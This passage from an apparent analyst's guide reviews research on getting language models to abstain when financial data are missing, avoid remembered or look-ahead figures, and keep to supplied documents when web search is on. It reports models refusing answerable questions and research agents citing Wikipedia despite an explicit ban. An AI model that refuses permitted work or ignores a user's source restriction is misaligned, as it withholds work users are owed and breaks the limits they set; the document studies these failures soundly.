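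Without special instructions, GPT-4o abstained on 69% of the questions where it should have, and o1 on 66%, averaged over the datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues then added a system prompt. Its main sentence on missing evidence included the instruction "don't provide a guess and respond 'I don't know'", which both bans speculation and permits abstention. Abstention rose in both ordinary models and reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The researchers present the gains in charts and describe the accompanying loss of precision as not significant.

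Precision here is the share of abstentions that were justified, so unlike the rate of false refusals, it depends on how many of the questions are unanswerable. Suppose a model abstains on 70% of unanswerable questions and 8% of answerable ones (invented figures). With 100 questions of each kind, 70 of its 78 abstentions are justified, for a precision of 90%. If the same model gets 1,000 requests, of which only 50 are unanswerable, it abstains correctly 35 times and wrongly 76 times, for a precision of 32%. A model with high precision on a benchmark full of unanswerable questions may therefore be wrong most of the times it abstains for an analyst whose reports are mostly complete.

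The prompt also told the model to ask for clarification when a question was underspecified, gave a date for the end of its knowledge and forbade stereotyping. No comparison isolates the effect of the sentence about guessing. The models are now old, and Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can give a model the ability to reason about uncertainty. They had found that reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their working but still gave a definite answer. This is a reason for analysts to require the model to state any doubt in its answer, beside the figure.

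*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) came closer to testing the parts of the instruction separately. Three small open-weight models answered general-knowledge questions from five supplied passages. One prompt told them to answer from the passages, and another added a rule to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information. When Setiawan removed the passages that held the answer, models given the added rule answered at most 3% of the questions, but Llama 3.1 8B answered fewer than 4% even without the rule.

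That leaves almost no room for the permission to improve results, probably because both prompts required every response to begin with a decision to "answer" or "abstain". The source-restriction prompt therefore already allowed the model to abstain. Usman's small models did much worse, even when each field allowed "insufficient evidence". Deciding once whether to answer, before filling in any fields, may be easier for a small model than deciding separately for each field, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

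Setiawan changed a name in one passage so that it supported the wrong person, and expected the models to abstain. His main finding is that, even with explicit permission to abstain, they answered 41.6% of these questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted name. Setiawan counts this as failure, but for an analyst who has asked for answers from the supplied data alone, repeating what the document contains is faithful, like the 8% return on equity calculated from a misprint. Checking answers against the model's own memory as well cut the rate to 13.3%, but it also discarded many correct answers, and a source restriction would forbid it.

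Results from small models reading short passages may also overstate how well the instruction works. *Sufficient Context (2024)* sorts questions by whether the supplied documents are enough to answer them. According to Setiawan's summary, it found that strong models often invent an answer when the documents are not enough.

Some prompts replace the general permission with a number, similar to the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a prompt that told models to answer a four-option question only if they were more than a given percentage confident, and otherwise to abstain and pass it to another model. The wording written for GPT-4o failed on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on only 34.4% above that. The researchers then generated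 20 paraphrases with the same meaning. At a threshold of 100%, where a model should abstain on nearly every question, only 13 of the 20 produced abstention rates above 80%. An analyst who switches models should therefore expect to test the wording again.

Wording can also change how often a model declines to answer without making it better at choosing when to decline. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) varies how strongly its prompts encourage refusal and how many of their worked examples end in "UNANSWERED" to control the model's overall tendency to refuse. An analyst who adds three examples of missing figures to a prompt, and none of complete ones, is probably making the same adjustment unintentionally.

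The obvious remedy is to include test questions that the model should answer. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), which tests questions about images, adds another control. It compares an instruction to decline when the image lacks the evidence with an instruction to refuse only harmful requests, although none of the questions is harmful. If a model refuses on safety grounds under the second instruction, it is reacting to the wording rather than recognising a gap in the evidence. The same design would work with a quarterly report in place of the image. The paper also tests each instruction before and after the question, and the effect of position would be useful to know for long reports.

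### How well models obey a source restriction

Every prompt in the FACTS Grounding benchmark contains a source restriction, such as "Do not rely on external knowledge or sources." *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) introduced the test, which pairs a request with a document of up to 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and requires a long answer. The documents cover finance, law, medicine, retail and technology. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reported results with newer judge models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 74.2%. GPT-5 scored 69.6%, Claude Opus 4.5 62.1%, GPT-5.1 50.0% and o4-mini 29.3%.

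An answer fails if it contains even one unsupported claim, so a long and mostly faithful summary can score zero. It also fails if it evades the request, for example by saying that the company "faced challenges" when the user asked why revenue fell in the third quarter. Without this second rule, the safest strategy would be to write almost nothing. Because answers can fail for evasion alone, a score of 70% doesn't imply that 30% of answers contained fabrications.

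The judge models also seem to be too severe. People rated about 79% of a sample of 320 answers as faithful to the document, while the two judges together would have given it a score of about 70%. Even allowing for this, a plain source restriction doesn't guarantee a faithful answer. Every prompt included the restriction, so it is unknown how much worse the models would do without it. The benchmark also excludes mathematical reasoning, which is most of what an analyst computing ratios needs.

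Error rates look much lower in *The Instruction Gap* (Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed, 2026). The three work at Yellow.ai, which builds AI support agents, and tested 13 models on 600 business queries with short extracts from a knowledge base. They told the models to use only those extracts and to give a fixed apology when they could not answer. Between 3% and 9% of answers contained unsupported material, and between 5% and 16% were abstentions.

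| Model | Correct | Unsupported material | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 3% | 9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 87% | 7% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 82% | 3% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81% | 8% | 11% |
| o4-mini | 78% | 5% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76% | 8% | 16% |

I think the gap between the two benchmarks comes mostly from the difference in tasks. o4-mini fails 71% of the time on long answers to long documents, but adds unsupported material in only 5% of short answers to short extracts. Asking for one ratio from a two-page extract is more like the short task, and asking for a commentary on an annual report is more like the long one.

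Tripathi and colleagues found that o4-mini abstained on many queries it could easily have answered, but they don't give a separate count of false refusals for any model. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites a more extreme case from another benchmark, HalluLens. In one task, Llama 3.1 405B would rank first if models were judged only by their rate of invented answers among the questions they attempted, but it refused 56.77% of the questions it should have answered.

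When Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned before answering, unsupported material fell from 8% to 3% and abstentions rose from 11% to 15%, while correct answers stayed about level. This contrasts with the AbstentionBench result that reasoning models abstain less. The models differ, but the prompt here also included an explicit restriction and a ready-made refusal, which gave the model instructions to reason about.

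Claude Sonnet 4 was both the grader and one of the models tested. Each prompt assigned the model one of five roles, and the two for product support and technical support included the words "Do not speculate". Tripathi and colleagues don't report results by role. A comparison would have given some evidence about the effect of banning speculation, where there is none now, although the roles also differed in many other ways.

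The prompt's fixed apology, "I am sorry I cannot answer your query with my current capability", is a poor example for financial work. It doesn't identify what is missing, so the reader cannot tell whether the report lacks the information or the model failed.

### Training a model to decline

A firm that runs its own model can also train it to abstain. Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues (2026) did this for banks in *FinRAG-12B*, the closest evidence in finance. They trained Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, on 98,648 examples. In 17,795 of these, the customer's question came with passages that were on the right topic but didn't contain the answer, and the correct response was "I don't know". *FinRAG-12B* describes these examples as 22% of the training mixture, but by its own counts they are 18% of the total, or 22 for every 100 other examples.

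The researchers tried proportions of such examples from 10% to 30%. With too few, the model still invented answers, while above 26% it began to refuse questions it could answer. The order of training mattered more. The model refused 46.5% of the test questions when they mixed all the data together, but 13.2% when they taught it to answer from sources first and added the banking examples afterward.

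On 258 banking questions, untrained Gemma refused 4.3%, the finished FinRAG-12B 12.0% and GPT-4.1 20.2%. Katerenchuk and colleagues call Gemma's rate unsafe and GPT-4.1's rate over-refusal, but they don't state how many questions should have been refused, and the rates are hard to judge without that number. In their other results, the model trained on everything at once correctly refused 47 questions, 39% of its 120 refusals. At least 18% of the 258 questions were therefore unanswerable, so GPT-4.1's 20.2% is not obviously too high. Its lower score on the answerable questions, 0.900 against FinRAG-12B's 0.936, is better evidence of over-refusal, though the measure penalises wrong answers as well as refusals.

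The trained model still answered many questions it should have declined, despite training on nearly 18,000 examples of declining. The version trained in two stages refused 34 questions; 19 of those refusals (56%) were correct and 15 were false. By the same arithmetic, it must also have answered at least 28 questions that it should have declined. The finished model refused 31 questions in all, so even if every refusal was right, it answered at least 16 that it should not have.

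The instruction may be part of the problem. The prompt told the model to say "I don't know" if "none of the provided sources are relevant". In the difficult cases, the sources are relevant but insufficient, such as a report that discusses the company's debt at length but never gives the interest expense. A model that followed the prompt literally would answer. If the untrained Gemma received the same wording, its low refusal rate may come as much from following the instruction as from a tendency to guess. The sample instruction avoids this problem by having the model check whether the report supports the figure.

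Katerenchuk and colleagues also compared FinRAG-12B with an older model at an American credit union. The share of queries resolved without a human rose from 77.4% to 84.5%. The increase is commercially useful, but it doesn't measure fabrication, since a customer who believes an invented answer may not ask for a human either.

Training doesn't replace the instruction. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of a model's training prompts included an explicit instruction to say "I don't know". The researchers hoped the habit would carry over to prompts without the instruction, but when they removed it from the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. FinRAG-12B used the same prompt in training and live service, so its results don't show how it would behave under a different one. A bank that buys such a model should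 ask for the exact wording used in training and keep it, or retest the model after any change.

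## Keeping remembered figures out of the analysis

A model that never guesses can still answer from memory, and in JurisTech's AirAsia test, remembered figures could be mistaken for invented ones. The sample instruction forbids remembered figures, but the model doesn't store them separately, where it could shut them off. It reads the prompt with the same weights that hold what it learned in training, and an instruction changes only the prompt, not the weights.

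### When the report and memory disagree

With the misprinted report, the supplied data support a return on equity of 8%, while the model's memory may support 14%. No single rule determines which figure appears in the answer. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that such a conflict does little harm when the task needs no outside knowledge, and more when it does. *Three Regimes* (2026) also divides conflicts into different kinds.

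The phrasing of the question matters too. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) gave GPT-4o a stock index's closing values for two days and asked about the next day. When they asked what the closing value was, GPT-4o got the direction of the S&P 500's move right on 81% of days. When they asked it to forecast the value, it got the direction right on only 49%, about chance, although the true values were just as available in its memory. When they left out the two earlier values, its forecasts got the direction right on 74% of days.

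Supplied data can replace remembered figures if the question asks the model to work from the data. "Calculate return on equity from the profit and equity in this report" is probably safer than "What was the company's return on equity?", which reads like a request to recall the figure.

Memory can also affect an answer without supplying any figure. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest asking whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what happened later. Later knowledge wouldn't change a reported number copied from a document, so memory should do little damage there, although the model may still have memorised the number. It would often change a judgement. A model that reads a 2007 article about the housing market has also read about the 2008 crash, so it may call the article's tone negative where a reader at the time would have called it optimistic. Listing the risks mentioned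 in a 2007 earnings call, the telephone conference at which a company's managers discuss results, also takes judgement, even though it resembles extraction. The model has to choose what counts as a risk, and its choice may reflect which risks came true. Researchers call this use of later information in a judgement about a past date *look-ahead bias*.

### How much models remember

Lopez-Lira and colleagues measured recall by giving GPT-4o only the name of a series and a date, then comparing its answer with the published value. They used a version from August 2024 whose training data end in October 2023.

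The model's figures for the American unemployment rate were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points over the 405 months from January 1990 to September 2023. Its figures for the S&P 500's daily close were off by an average of 0.61% over 8,488 trading days, but the average error rose to 16.9% for dates after the training cutoff. To get answers for those later dates, the researchers had falsely told the model that its knowledge ran to the end of 2025, and it guessed a value for 292 of 354 days.

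GPT-4o recalled share prices much less accurately for small companies. Over the last ten years before the cutoff, its month-end prices were off by an average of 3.2% for the largest fifth of companies and 15.2% for the smallest fifth. It still gave a price for more than 98% of the small-company questions. When analysing small companies, inaccurate remembered figures are therefore a greater risk than accurate ones. Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model, also recalled the unemployment rate closely but was less exact on share indices. These tests covered only prices and economic statistics, so they don't show how well a model remembers a company's revenue or interest expense.

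A remembered figure can also mix different published versions of the same number. In *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve staff study, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 3.5 for economic statistics and averaged ten answers to each question. The answers were fairly accurate for unemployment and consumer prices back to the Second World War, but missed many of the short swings in economic growth. The growth figures mixed first estimates with later revisions, whichever the researchers asked for. Companies also restate their accounts, so a remembered revenue figure could match neither the original report nor the restated one.

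Crane and colleagues also found what they call "suggestive evidence" that the model's estimate for one period drew on the values of later periods, even when they told it to ignore future information. For a typical past date, there was a good chance that the model wrongly treated some major statistic as already published.

### Telling the model to stop at a date

An instruction to ignore everything after a certain date is a close relative of "do not use figures you remember", and researchers have tested it more. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the first estimate of American economic growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023, and set a false knowledge limit at the end of 2010. They put the limit in one of two places, or in both:

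- The system prompt stated a knowledge cutoff of 31 December 2010 and a current date of 1 October 2023.
- The user's message asked the model to "please restrict your knowledge pool to the end of 2010".

An answer counted as accurate if it fell on the right side of 2.5% growth. With no limit, 96% of answers for the whole period were accurate. The table gives the results for quarters after 2010, whose growth figures the model should have declined to recall.

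| Where the limit appeared | Answered | Refused | Accurate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 50 | 1 | 98% |
| User's message only | 18 | 32 | 67% |
| Both | 13 | 38 | 69% |

The paper's introduction and conclusion present the 98% as proof that instructions fail. That figure comes from the first row, where the system prompt made a false statement about the model's knowledge but never told it to ignore anything. When the user's message did tell it to, GPT-4o refused 32 of 50 questions, even though the prompt also required "a precise numerical answer". It was less accurate on the rest, with an average error of 0.6 percentage points instead of 0.05.

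Lopez-Lira and colleagues compare the 98% with an accuracy of 40% after the real cutoff. That 40% comes from six quarters at most, so it can't show whether the 67% and 69% reflect leftover memory.

The same kind of request did much less in their other test, so an instruction that works for one kind of figure may have almost no effect on another. The user's message told GPT-4o not to use any knowledge from after the previous day, then asked for the S&P 500's close. The model refused only 42 of about 8,500 questions and was off by 0.81%, compared with 0.61% without the request.

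Lopez-Lira and colleagues also argue that no result of this kind could prove that an instruction works. They distinguish the answer a model gives when told to respect a chosen date (*Y*) from the answer it would have given if its training had stopped at that date (*Y*\*). A model that gets *Y* right may have reasoned well or remembered the outcome, and one that gets it wrong may have reasoned badly, or remembered the outcome and answered as a less informed model would. They prove that, without further assumptions, any observed *Y* is compatible with every possible *Y*\*. The same holds for a model retrained to "forget", because an outsider can't distinguish forgetting from learning to withhold what it remembers.

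The proof is a serious problem for anyone who tests trading strategies on past data. It matters less for ratios, which, unlike forecasts, can be checked against the report. If both inputs to a return on equity are there and the division is right, it makes no difference whether the model also remembered the result.

### The same figures under a different date

A better test for an analyst's purposes keeps the supplied data fixed and changes only the cue that could lead the model to recall figures. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, did this at the Bank of Russia. One prompt set the current date to 15 May 2005, gave an American interest rate of 3.0%, growth of 3.6% and inflation of 3.5%, and asked for the interest rate a year later. It opened with a warning in capitals not to use any knowledge from after May 2002 except the statistics supplied. A second prompt contained the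 same figures and warning but set the current date to February 2030.

If a model relied only on the three figures and on general economics learned before 2002, the two sets of forecasts should be similar. Eliseev and Seleznev repeated the comparison for interest rates, inflation and growth at 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 forecasts per prompt. The two sets differed on all three quantities for Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

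The gaps were widest around the financial crisis and the pandemic. When the November 2008 statistics carried their real date, the models usually treated them as the start of a recession and forecast lower growth, inflation and interest rates than when the same statistics were dated 2030. In a version of the test that allowed knowledge up to the forecast date, Qwen3's explanation for an inflation forecast as of August 2008 cited the fall in oil prices "in late 2008 and early 2009". DeepSeek-V3.1's explanations for November 2008 often cited only the supplied figures, and in those cases only the comparison with 2030 revealed the difference.

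A model can fail the test without having looked ahead, because it might respond to the date itself or mistake the current date for the knowledge limit. Eliseev and Seleznev checked the first possibility by trying different future dates, for which the models had nothing to remember. The forecasts shifted somewhat, and Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the season, but for most dates these shifts were much smaller than the gap between forecasts with real and fake dates. This strongly suggests that the models made some use of memory, though the exact amount is uncertain.

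These three models came out in 2025 and are the newest in the experiments described here. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 date from 2024. Eliseev and Seleznev also chose models without a reasoning stage because those respond faster. Newer models may follow such instructions better, but they may also have memorized more, so these results don't show whether they would do better or worse.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, offer a test that measures memory first and then asks whether the forecasts depend on it. They give the model only a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and ask whether the share price rose or fell that day, with "unknown" as a third option. Their measure of recall is

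recall = P(up) + P(down)

where each P is the probability the model gives to that answer. On 28 July 2020 the photography company Kodak announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares jumped by about 318% the next day. Asked about that next day, with no mention of the loan, Llama-3.3-70B gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999.

Gao and colleagues then had the model predict share returns from news headlines, and found that its predictions worked better where recall was high. An increase in recall of one standard deviation strengthened the link between prediction and return by about a third. For predictions of company investment from earnings calls, the gain was about 12%. Both effects lost statistical significance for dates after the model's training cutoff, as they should if memory caused them. The test needs the model's probabilities, which not every supplier provides,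 and many forecasts with known outcomes, so it suits a firm checking a forecasting system better than an analyst with one report.

### Masking names

If a company's name leads a model to recall memorized information, an obvious remedy is to remove the name. Lopez-Lira and colleagues had a model replace every name, place, product, date and number in the opening statements of earnings calls with placeholders such as "name_x" and "number_a". They then asked GPT-4o to identify the company, the quarter and the year.

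| Calls from | Company identified | Quarter and year identified |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 100% | 93% |
| Microsoft | 100% | 1% |
| Amazon | 85% | 4% |
| Largest third of companies | 66% | 8% |
| Middle third | 41% | 7% |
| Smallest third | 31% | 6% |

One masked statement mentioned a retail division, design centers, production delays and a change in tax law. GPT-4o correctly identified the company as Ethan Allen, a furniture company, and the period as the first quarter of 2018.

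Short texts are much safer. GPT-4o named the right company from a single masked headline 7.5% of the time among the very largest companies. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that this is five times the rate of random guessing. However, always naming the company with the most headlines would have been right 7.0% of the time. When they supplied a month of headlines at once, the rate for seven large technology companies rose to 70%.

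GPT-4o also identified companies 29% of the time from grouped headlines published after its training cutoff, compared with 21% of the time from earlier ones. It can't have memorised the later headlines, so it must have recognised the companies from the kind of business described. Removing more names won't prevent this, because a useful document has to describe the business.

Masking also removes useful information. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss on 2,488 earnings calls held after October 2023, when the models' training data end. GPT-4o-mini read each call in its original form and in two masked forms, and estimated the chance that the rating agency S&P would downgrade the company's credit within a year. An increase of one standard deviation in the estimate from the original text was associated with a 6.1-point higher probability of an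 actual downgrade, compared with 4.7 and 4.9 points for the masked texts. After accounting for the estimate from the original text, Wu and colleagues found no detectable additional information in the masked estimates.

Remembered outcomes can't easily explain the difference, because the downgrades happened after the cutoff. Wu and colleagues also found that the original text's advantage was no larger in the preceding year, when the model could have remembered some outcomes. In their example, 10,000 layoffs are a sign of deeper trouble at a struggling retailer but may be a sign of discipline at a profitable technology company. After masking, both announcements read "FIRM_1 announced it will lay off NUMBER_1 employees".

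About 41% of the loss came from evidence that the model stopped citing or replaced with a different passage. The other 59% came from passages that it still cited but judged differently. Keeping the numbers, or the names of companies and people, recovered more of the lost accuracy than keeping places or other details.

A source restriction is meant to cause part of this loss. If the model judges the layoffs by what it remembers about the retailer, an analyst who wants an answer from the report alone should be glad to lose that judgement. But the analyst still needs the numbers, because nobody can compute a ratio from "number_a" and "number_b". The analyst can therefore mask the company's name but not its accounts, and the accounts alone may identify a well-known company.

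A masking program that swaps each name or number for a placeholder left 67% of company names identifiable, while a language model that masked, tested and paraphrased the text for up to three rounds left 9%. The 9% is a favourable figure because the procedure kept rewriting a text until it passed a similar identification test or ran out of rounds. But the language model's method lost no more predictive accuracy than the simpler program, so an analyst who masks a text has little reason to use placeholders alone.

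### Changing the figures or the date

An analyst can also leave the names unchanged and alter the numbers. According to Lopez-Lira and colleagues, Bradford Levy (2024) found that changing the figures in financial statements made models' predictions no better than chance, and conjectured that the models had been relying on memory.

An analyst can multiply every monetary amount in the report by 1.5 without changing the ratios between them. Net profit becomes 18 million and equity 225 million, and return on equity is still 8%. A model that used the remembered profit of 12 million would get 5.3%, which would reveal the error. This suggestion is untested and has limits. The analyst has to scale amounts in the text and notes as well as in the tables, including fixed thresholds such as a minimum cash balance in a loan agreement, but leave share counts unchanged.

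Shifting the date is easier. In the explanations that Eliseev and Seleznev read, forecasts dated 2030 hardly ever referred to events after the permitted limit. They think such forecasts could be used to test models on old data, but only if the model passes their first test, and none did. A false or hidden date can also do harm, for example when an analyst needs the tax on a sale, because the sale date determines which rule applies.

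### Reports newer than the model's training

A model can't remember a report published after its training data end. Testing on such reports is the cleanest remedy for forecasting research, and Lopez-Lira and colleagues recommend that researchers rely on it exclusively. However, it leaves few observations. A model may be only a year old, which gives four quarters of data, and they show that this is too few to distinguish real skill from memory by comparing accuracy before and after the cutoff.

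This quarter's report usually comes out after the model's training cutoff, so the model can't recall a revenue figure missing from the supplied data, although it may still guess one, as GPT-4o did with share prices after its cutoff. But it can recall last year's revenue, an old segment structure or a tax rule that has since changed. Comparisons with earlier periods therefore deserve the most suspicion, and the analyst can reduce the risk by supplying the earlier reports too.

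Eliseev and Seleznev prefer to count from a model's release date rather than its published cutoff date, because the model's knowledge often doesn't end at that cutoff.

Some researchers avoid the problem by training models only on text from before a chosen date. Gao and colleagues mention a 2026 model with 4 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of dated text. Such models are far smaller and less capable than the leading ones, so they suit research on past forecasts more than everyday analysis.

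### Subtracting memory from the answer

The last remedy changes how the model picks its words. Before each word, a model gives every candidate a score, called a *logit*, and a function called *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities: it raises the constant *e* to each score and divides by the total. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, present a method called FinCAD that computes the scores twice. One set comes from the full prompt with the supplied data. The other comes from a prompt that has the company and the date but no data, and asks the model to recall what it knows. The method then combines the two:

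probabilities = softmax((1 + *a*) · context logits − *a* · memory logits)

where *a* sets how strongly to subtract memory. Suppose the model must choose between "buy" and "hold", and *a* is 0.5.

| | Buy | Hold | Probability of buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context logits | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.62 |
| Memory logits | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.88 |
| Combined | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 1.5 | 1.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 1.0 = 1.75 | 0.44 |

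The model has a 62% chance of buying when given the supplied data, but a much higher chance from memory alone. Subtracting the effect of memory lowers the 62% to 44%. The formula also amplifies the effect of the supplied data, so it would have raised the chance of buying to 68% if memory had favoured neither choice.

The value of *a* must therefore be high only where the model remembers something. To set it, Li and colleagues have the model complete the phrase "After [date], [company] stock went" and compare the scores for "up" and "down". If the gap between the scores is larger than usual for that company, *a* rises. A gap that is the same for every date probably reflects a general bias in the company's favor, so *a* stays low.

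FinCAD was tested in a simulation where a model receives a summary of past prices and decides each day whether to buy, sell or hold. Trading NVIDIA shares from 2010 to 2020, Qwen2.5-14B turned $100,000 into $1,089,000 without FinCAD and $237,000 with it. For 2025, after the model's training cutoff, its result was the same with and without FinCAD.

In their main comparison, Li and colleagues had eleven models of 7 to 14 billion weights trade a fund that tracks the S&P 500. They ranked the models by Sharpe ratio, which is the return above a safe interest rate divided by how much the returns fluctuate. They compared the ranking for 2010–2020 with the one for 2025, whose prices no model could have memorized. A rank agreement of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated. The averages in the last column come from the Sharpe ratios they publish for each model.

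| Method | Rank agreement with 2025 | Average Sharpe ratio, 2010–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline prompt | 0.779 | 0.34 |
| Masked names | 0.547 | 0.30 |
| Strengthened instruction | 0.482 | 0.38 |
| FinCAD | 0.846 | 0.18 |

The experiment compares two restrictions, so it can't show what a source restriction achieves compared with none. The baseline prompt already told the model to "Base your decision ONLY on the data provided" and to use no knowledge of later events. The strengthened version, which appeared to make things worse, dropped that sentence and instead told the model that it had no knowledge of anything after the date and must not recall the stock's future. It was firmer about the future but less explicit about the supplied data.

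Rank agreement is also an indirect measure of memory use. Two rankings can agree even if every model relied on memory to the same degree, and they can disagree because 2025 was an unusual year. The average Sharpe ratios are a little more direct, because remembering prices should inflate them. They fell for all eleven models under FinCAD and rose for seven under the strengthened instruction, which suggests the instruction did not suppress memory. But each model ran only once per condition, with random sampling, and FinCAD could also lower returns by making decisions worse.

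Li and colleagues report that FinCAD's lead in rank agreement disappears when they leave out one model, Qwen2.5-14B, which ranked second on the old data but seventh in 2025. Without that model, agreement recalculated from their table is about 0.94 for the baseline and 0.89 for FinCAD.

FinCAD's side effects matter more for work with ratios, because it can weaken a model's arithmetic. Li and colleagues also ran five of the models on general tests with a fixed *a*. Average accuracy stayed within two points for four of them, but on school arithmetic Llama-3.1-8B lost 4.9 points, Starling-7B 6.9 and DeepSeek-7B 21.3. They also found that FinCAD changed few decisions when the model always picked its most probable word, a setting many analysts choose to get repeatable figures, so they ran the trading tests with random sampling. The method needs access to the model's logits, which rules out services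 that return only text. Li and colleagues measured its benefit only on trading decisions, so nobody has shown that it helps a model copy the right revenue figure from a report.

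## Keeping to the supplied documents when web search is allowed

When web search is on, outside figures can enter the prompt alongside the report. An analyst can turn off search, unlike the model's memory, but may need it for a share price, a competitor's results or a line item missing from the report. The risks depend on how much of the web the model can reach and on whether software or only an instruction sets that limit.

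| Setting | What the model can reach | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search as a supplement | The report and the web | An outside figure replaces the supplied one, or the answer mixes the two without labels |
| Search forbidden by instruction | The report and, if it disobeys, the web | The model searches anyway, and the answer may not show it |
| Search switched off or limited to named sites | The report and at most a few sites | An allowed site holds a restated figure or one for another period; the model falls back on memory or a guess |

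Mixing sources can do more harm than relying on the wrong one. Suppose the invented company later finds an accounting error and, in its next report, restates the quarter's net profit from 12 million to 10.5 million and equity from 150 million to 140 million. A model with the original report and a search tool could calculate four different returns on equity, two of them by combining profit from one report with equity from the other.

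| | Equity as first reported (150) | Equity as restated (140) |
|---|---|---|
| Profit as first reported (12) | 8.0% | 8.6% |
| Profit as restated (10.5) | 7.0% | 7.5% |

Only the 8.0% and the 7.5% are consistent answers, each describing one version of the accounts. The other two fall outside the range of 7.5% to 8.0%. But the company published all four inputs, so a colleague who looks up the numbers will find them all.

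A figure for the wrong period can be just as hard to notice. If the search tool finds revenue of 230 million for the same quarter a year earlier, net margin comes out at 5.2%, close enough to the correct 5% to pass a quick check.

### What search adds to financial questions

Search helps most when the model has no documents. *FinSearchComp* (Hu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) contains 635 questions that each require at least one call to an outside tool. Some ask for a current price, such as IBM's latest close, and some ask for a past figure, such as Starbucks' total assets on 27 September 2020. Others require a longer investigation, such as finding the month since 2010 in which the S&P 500 rose most.

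Hu and colleagues tested 21 models and products in August 2025. On the questions about global markets, Grok 4 with web search scored 68.9% and GPT-5-Thinking 63.9%, while financial experts using search tools averaged 75%. On the questions about Greater China, every product scored more than 34 points below the experts. They report that web search and financial data plugins improved results substantially, as one would expect with questions of this kind.

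The errors they describe are more relevant to an analyst who already has a report. Models relied on outdated pages, mixed up reporting periods, and combined amounts in different units or currencies. Some took the wrong number from a valid source, such as an opening price instead of a closing price. Others used ordinary web search when a specialised data plugin would have been more reliable.

The benchmark probably understates the problem of restated figures, because its designers avoided numbers prone to later revision where they could and accepted a range of answers for many others. An analyst working from last year's accounts can't avoid revisions in the same way.

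*FinNextAssist* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much search helps on another benchmark, FinDeepResearch. Models that only reasoned averaged 20.6, models that could also search averaged 24.2, and deep research systems, which search and read repeatedly before writing a report, averaged 32.0. These averages cover different models, so the differences aren't purely the effect of search. Deep research systems ranged from 17.7 to 38.0, and two of the simpler search set-ups scored higher than the weaker deep research systems. *FinNextAssist* concludes that how well a system combines its evidence matters more than its type.

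The gain from web search disappears when the model already has the right documents. In *Fin-RATE*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 7,500 questions about 43 companies' filings with the American securities regulator. They gave each model the passages needed to answer them and ran GPT-4.1 with and without web search.

| Type of question | Correct without search | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|
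| One passage from one filing | 38.6% | 37.6% |
| Comparison between companies | 28.9% | 27.3% |
| One company over several years | 32.3% | 30.5% |

With search, GPT-4.1 answered 2,385 questions correctly, down from 2,493 without it. All three scores fell slightly. If we treat the two runs as independent samples, chance would produce an overall gap this large about 6% of the time, so the results are better evidence that search didn't help than that it did harm. Jiang and colleagues ran GPT-5 only with search on, so we can't tell from its higher scores what search contributed.

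Overall, the number of correct answers fell by 108, while partial answers rose by 77, answers with factual errors by 21 and failures to address the question by 10. If web figures had regularly replaced supplied ones, factual errors would probably account for more of the loss.

But the grading could easily have missed outside figures. The judge models compared each answer with a reference answer and marked it wrong only if it contradicted the reference. They were told not to penalise additional information, so an answer could contain several unlabelled figures from the web and still count as correct. The scores also don't show how often GPT-4.1 searched.

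*Fin-RATE* comes close to testing a source restriction with search allowed, because it supplies financial documents and compares the same model with and without search. However, its prompt asked for an answer "based on the provided context" and didn't forbid outside evidence. A full test would add that ban and count every figure that came from outside the documents. It would also include incomplete reports, such as one without a revenue line, because a missing figure gives the model a reason to look further. Jiang and colleagues kept only questions that the supplied passages could answer, so search had little to add.

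### Forbidding a source by instruction

In *Wiki Live Challenge*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether research agents obey a ban on one source. They asked agents to research and write articles, without using Wikipedia, on the subjects of 100 recent Wikipedia articles that had passed the site's quality review. When a system asked the user to confirm its plan before starting, the researchers repeated the ban: "Always exclude the search or reading of Wikipedia pages."

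They then counted the statements that cited the original article, which the agent was supposed to avoid. The table also gives the share of that article's facts that each agent's text covered, excluding statements that cited the article.

| System | Statements citing the forbidden article | Facts covered by other statements |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research | 33.77% | 29.21% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Deep Research | 23.35% | 28.83% |
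| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 14.74% | 30.76% |
| Qwen-3-max Deep Research | 4.67% | 22.22% |
| LangChain with GPT-4.1 | 1.13% | 7.08% |
| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 0.83% | 25.12% |
| LangChain with GPT-5 | 0.09% | 20.96% |
| Doubao Deep Research | 0.00% | 22.97% |
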